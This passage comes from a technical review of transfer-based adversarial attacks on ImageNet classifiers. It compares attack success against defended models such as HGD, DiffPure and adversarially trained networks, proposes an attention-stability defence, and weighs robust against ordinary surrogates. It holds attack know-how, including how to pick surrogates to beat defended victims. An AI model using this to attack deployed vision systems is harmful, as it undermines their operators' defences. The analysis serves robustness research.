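I-FGSM's success rate is twice as high on the adversarially trained model as on ordinary ones only because of the model's clean error, which the benchmark doesn't report. The lowest untargeted rate on the model is 38.4%, so its clean error is probably no higher than that, unless the attack corrected more mistakes than it caused. It is probably not far below 38% either, because switching from I-FGSM to MI-FGSM adds 21 points on VGG-16 but less than one point here, which suggests that neither attack had much effect. High clean errors are common among defended models. The 17 defended ImageNet models that Fenaux and colleagues tested had an average clean error of 28%.

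If the clean error is 38.4%, MI-FGSM turns about 4% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones, BFA 10% and PGN 17%. If the clean error is 35%, the shares are 9%, 15% and 22%. In either case, BFA, the best importance-weighted attack, has a small effect on this model. PGN, which uses only gradients and is weaker than BFA on ordinary victims, has a larger effect here.

Targeted attacks avoid the problem because an ordinary mistake almost never lands on the target class. Everywhere Attack, which plants the target class in many parts of the image, succeeds 44.5% of the time on Inception-v3 and 56.3% on HGD, but only 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. CFM, which mixes in features from other images, also succeeds 0.2% of the time there. Only OPS does well, with a printed rate of 45.2%, but this figure should be treated with caution because it is higher than OPS's rate on any ordinary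 victim except the surrogate.

HGD stops weak attacks but hardly affects strong ones. MI-FGSM succeeds against it 17.9% of the time, while BFA succeeds 78.0% of the time, close to its average on ordinary victims. For a strong attack, the denoiser is little more than part of another ordinary network, so a high success rate on a "defended" model can be weak evidence that an attack works against robust features.

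The DiffPure results are the least favourable to maps. TIM fools ordinary victims less than half as often as BFA, P2FA or MuMoDIG, but beats all three on DiffPure. TIM smooths the gradient, which gives a coarser perturbation that should be harder to remove along with the noise. PGN and MEF do better still, perhaps because they look for images where small changes barely affect the loss. If the purifier changes such an image slightly, the perturbation is more likely to still work. A guided attack might therefore gain more against DiffPure from a coarser perturbation than from a better estimate of which features matter.

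### Training for a stable attention map

If guided attacks work by disturbing the attention map, a defender could train the victim to keep its map still. A simple version adds a penalty to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \Big( L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) + \beta\, D\big(M^y(x+\delta), M^y(x)\big) \Big)\Big]$$

Here $M^y$ is the victim's map for the correct class, $D$ is a distance between maps, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The inner maximum has the same form as the objective of the Attention-guided Transfer Attack (ATA), but it is computed on the victim instead of a surrogate.

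Stabilising the correct class's map does not guarantee a correct prediction. Suppose the correct class is "dog", and its map has a total strength of 10 while the map for "wolf" has 8. If a perturbation raises the "wolf" map to 12 and leaves the "dog" map unchanged, the penalty is zero, but the network may now answer "wolf". AoA can exploit this because its loss rewards strengthening the rival's map. The defender would need to stabilise the rival classes' maps as well. The classification loss also has to stay in the objective, because otherwise a network could reduce the penalty to zero by producing the same map for every image.

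Neither the benchmark nor the experiments by Chen and colleagues include a defence of this kind. HGD and the denoising ResNeXt-101 are the nearest, because both try to preserve internal features. BFA succeeds against HGD, but AoA fails against the ResNeXt-101. The ResNeXt-101 was also adversarially trained, which could explain its robustness without the denoising blocks. To test whether stable attention stops guided transfer in particular, one could compare a guided and a gradient-only attack that fool an ordinary victim equally often. A defence that works by stabilising the attention map should weaken the guided attack more.

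### Crafting the perturbation on a robust surrogate

Almost all the attacks above use an ordinary surrogate. In December 2025, Awad and colleagues reported that attacks transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates. They trained 36 architectures adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. The main experiment used both versions of four small surrogates and eight larger victims, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with Momentum Integrated Gradients (MIG), which follows an integrated-gradients map, at a perturbation budget of 16/255.

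Awad and colleagues report the victims' remaining accuracy. The table shows this as error rates in per cent, and each cell is the average over 32 surrogate-victim pairs.

| Surrogate | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 86.8 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary | 51.9 | 67.1 |

Replacing an ordinary surrogate with a robust one raises error by 35 points for robust victims and 6 points for ordinary ones. The victims' clean error can't explain these differences, because the victims within each column are the same. Awad and colleagues also compare the two columns, and take the high error of robust victims attacked from robust surrogates as a sign that adversarial training gives different networks similar features. That comparison is less reliable, because robust models often make more mistakes on clean images.

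Fenaux and colleagues found a different pattern in a larger study of nine attacks and 181 models. Their attacks worked best when the surrogate and victim were both ordinary or both robust. On ImageNet, ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary victims by 25 points more than the best robust surrogate did. Against robust victims, even the weakest robust surrogate outperformed the ordinary ones by 1.7 points on average.

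The perturbation budget may explain much of the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues allowed changes of 4/255 on ImageNet, a quarter of the budget that Awad and colleagues used. A robust model's features are by design hard to change with a small perturbation, so an attack aimed at them may need a larger budget. The two studies also used different attacks and surrogates, so settling the question would require a test that varies only the budget.

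The answer matters to an attacker who doesn't know whether the victim has a defence. In the ImageNet averages from Fenaux and colleagues, choosing the best robust surrogate loses about 25 points if the victim is ordinary and gains at least 1.7 points if it is robust. If $q$ is the probability that the victim is robust and the gain is 1.7 points, this choice is better on average when $1.7q > 25(1-q)$, or $q$ is above about 94%. A larger gain lowers this threshold. In the results from Awad and colleagues, the robust surrogate is better whether or not the victim is robust. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a defender can benefit from not disclosing whether the model has a defence.

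In the 2026 benchmark, too, changing the surrogate works better against the adversarially trained model than adding a map. The DRA attack fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that its gradients better match the way images of each class are distributed. DRA reaches 70.8% against the adversarially trained model, compared with 44.6% for BFA and 60.9% for OPS. Against randomised smoothing, it reaches 85.7%.

For guided attacks, these results suggest taking the map from a robust surrogate when the victim is likely to be robust, at least at the usual budget of 16/255. FIA and its successors would then need to craft the whole attack on the robust network, because their importance weights belong to one network's internal activations and have no meaning in another. Pixel maps are easier to transfer between networks, so an attacker could combine a Grad-CAM map from a robust network with the gradient from an ordinary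 one, or the reverse. Awad and colleagues always take both from the same surrogate and use MIG throughout the main experiment, so their gain could come entirely from the robust network's gradients. Running all four combinations of map and gradient, with a gradient-only attack on each surrogate for comparison, would show whether a robust model's map is also a better guide.
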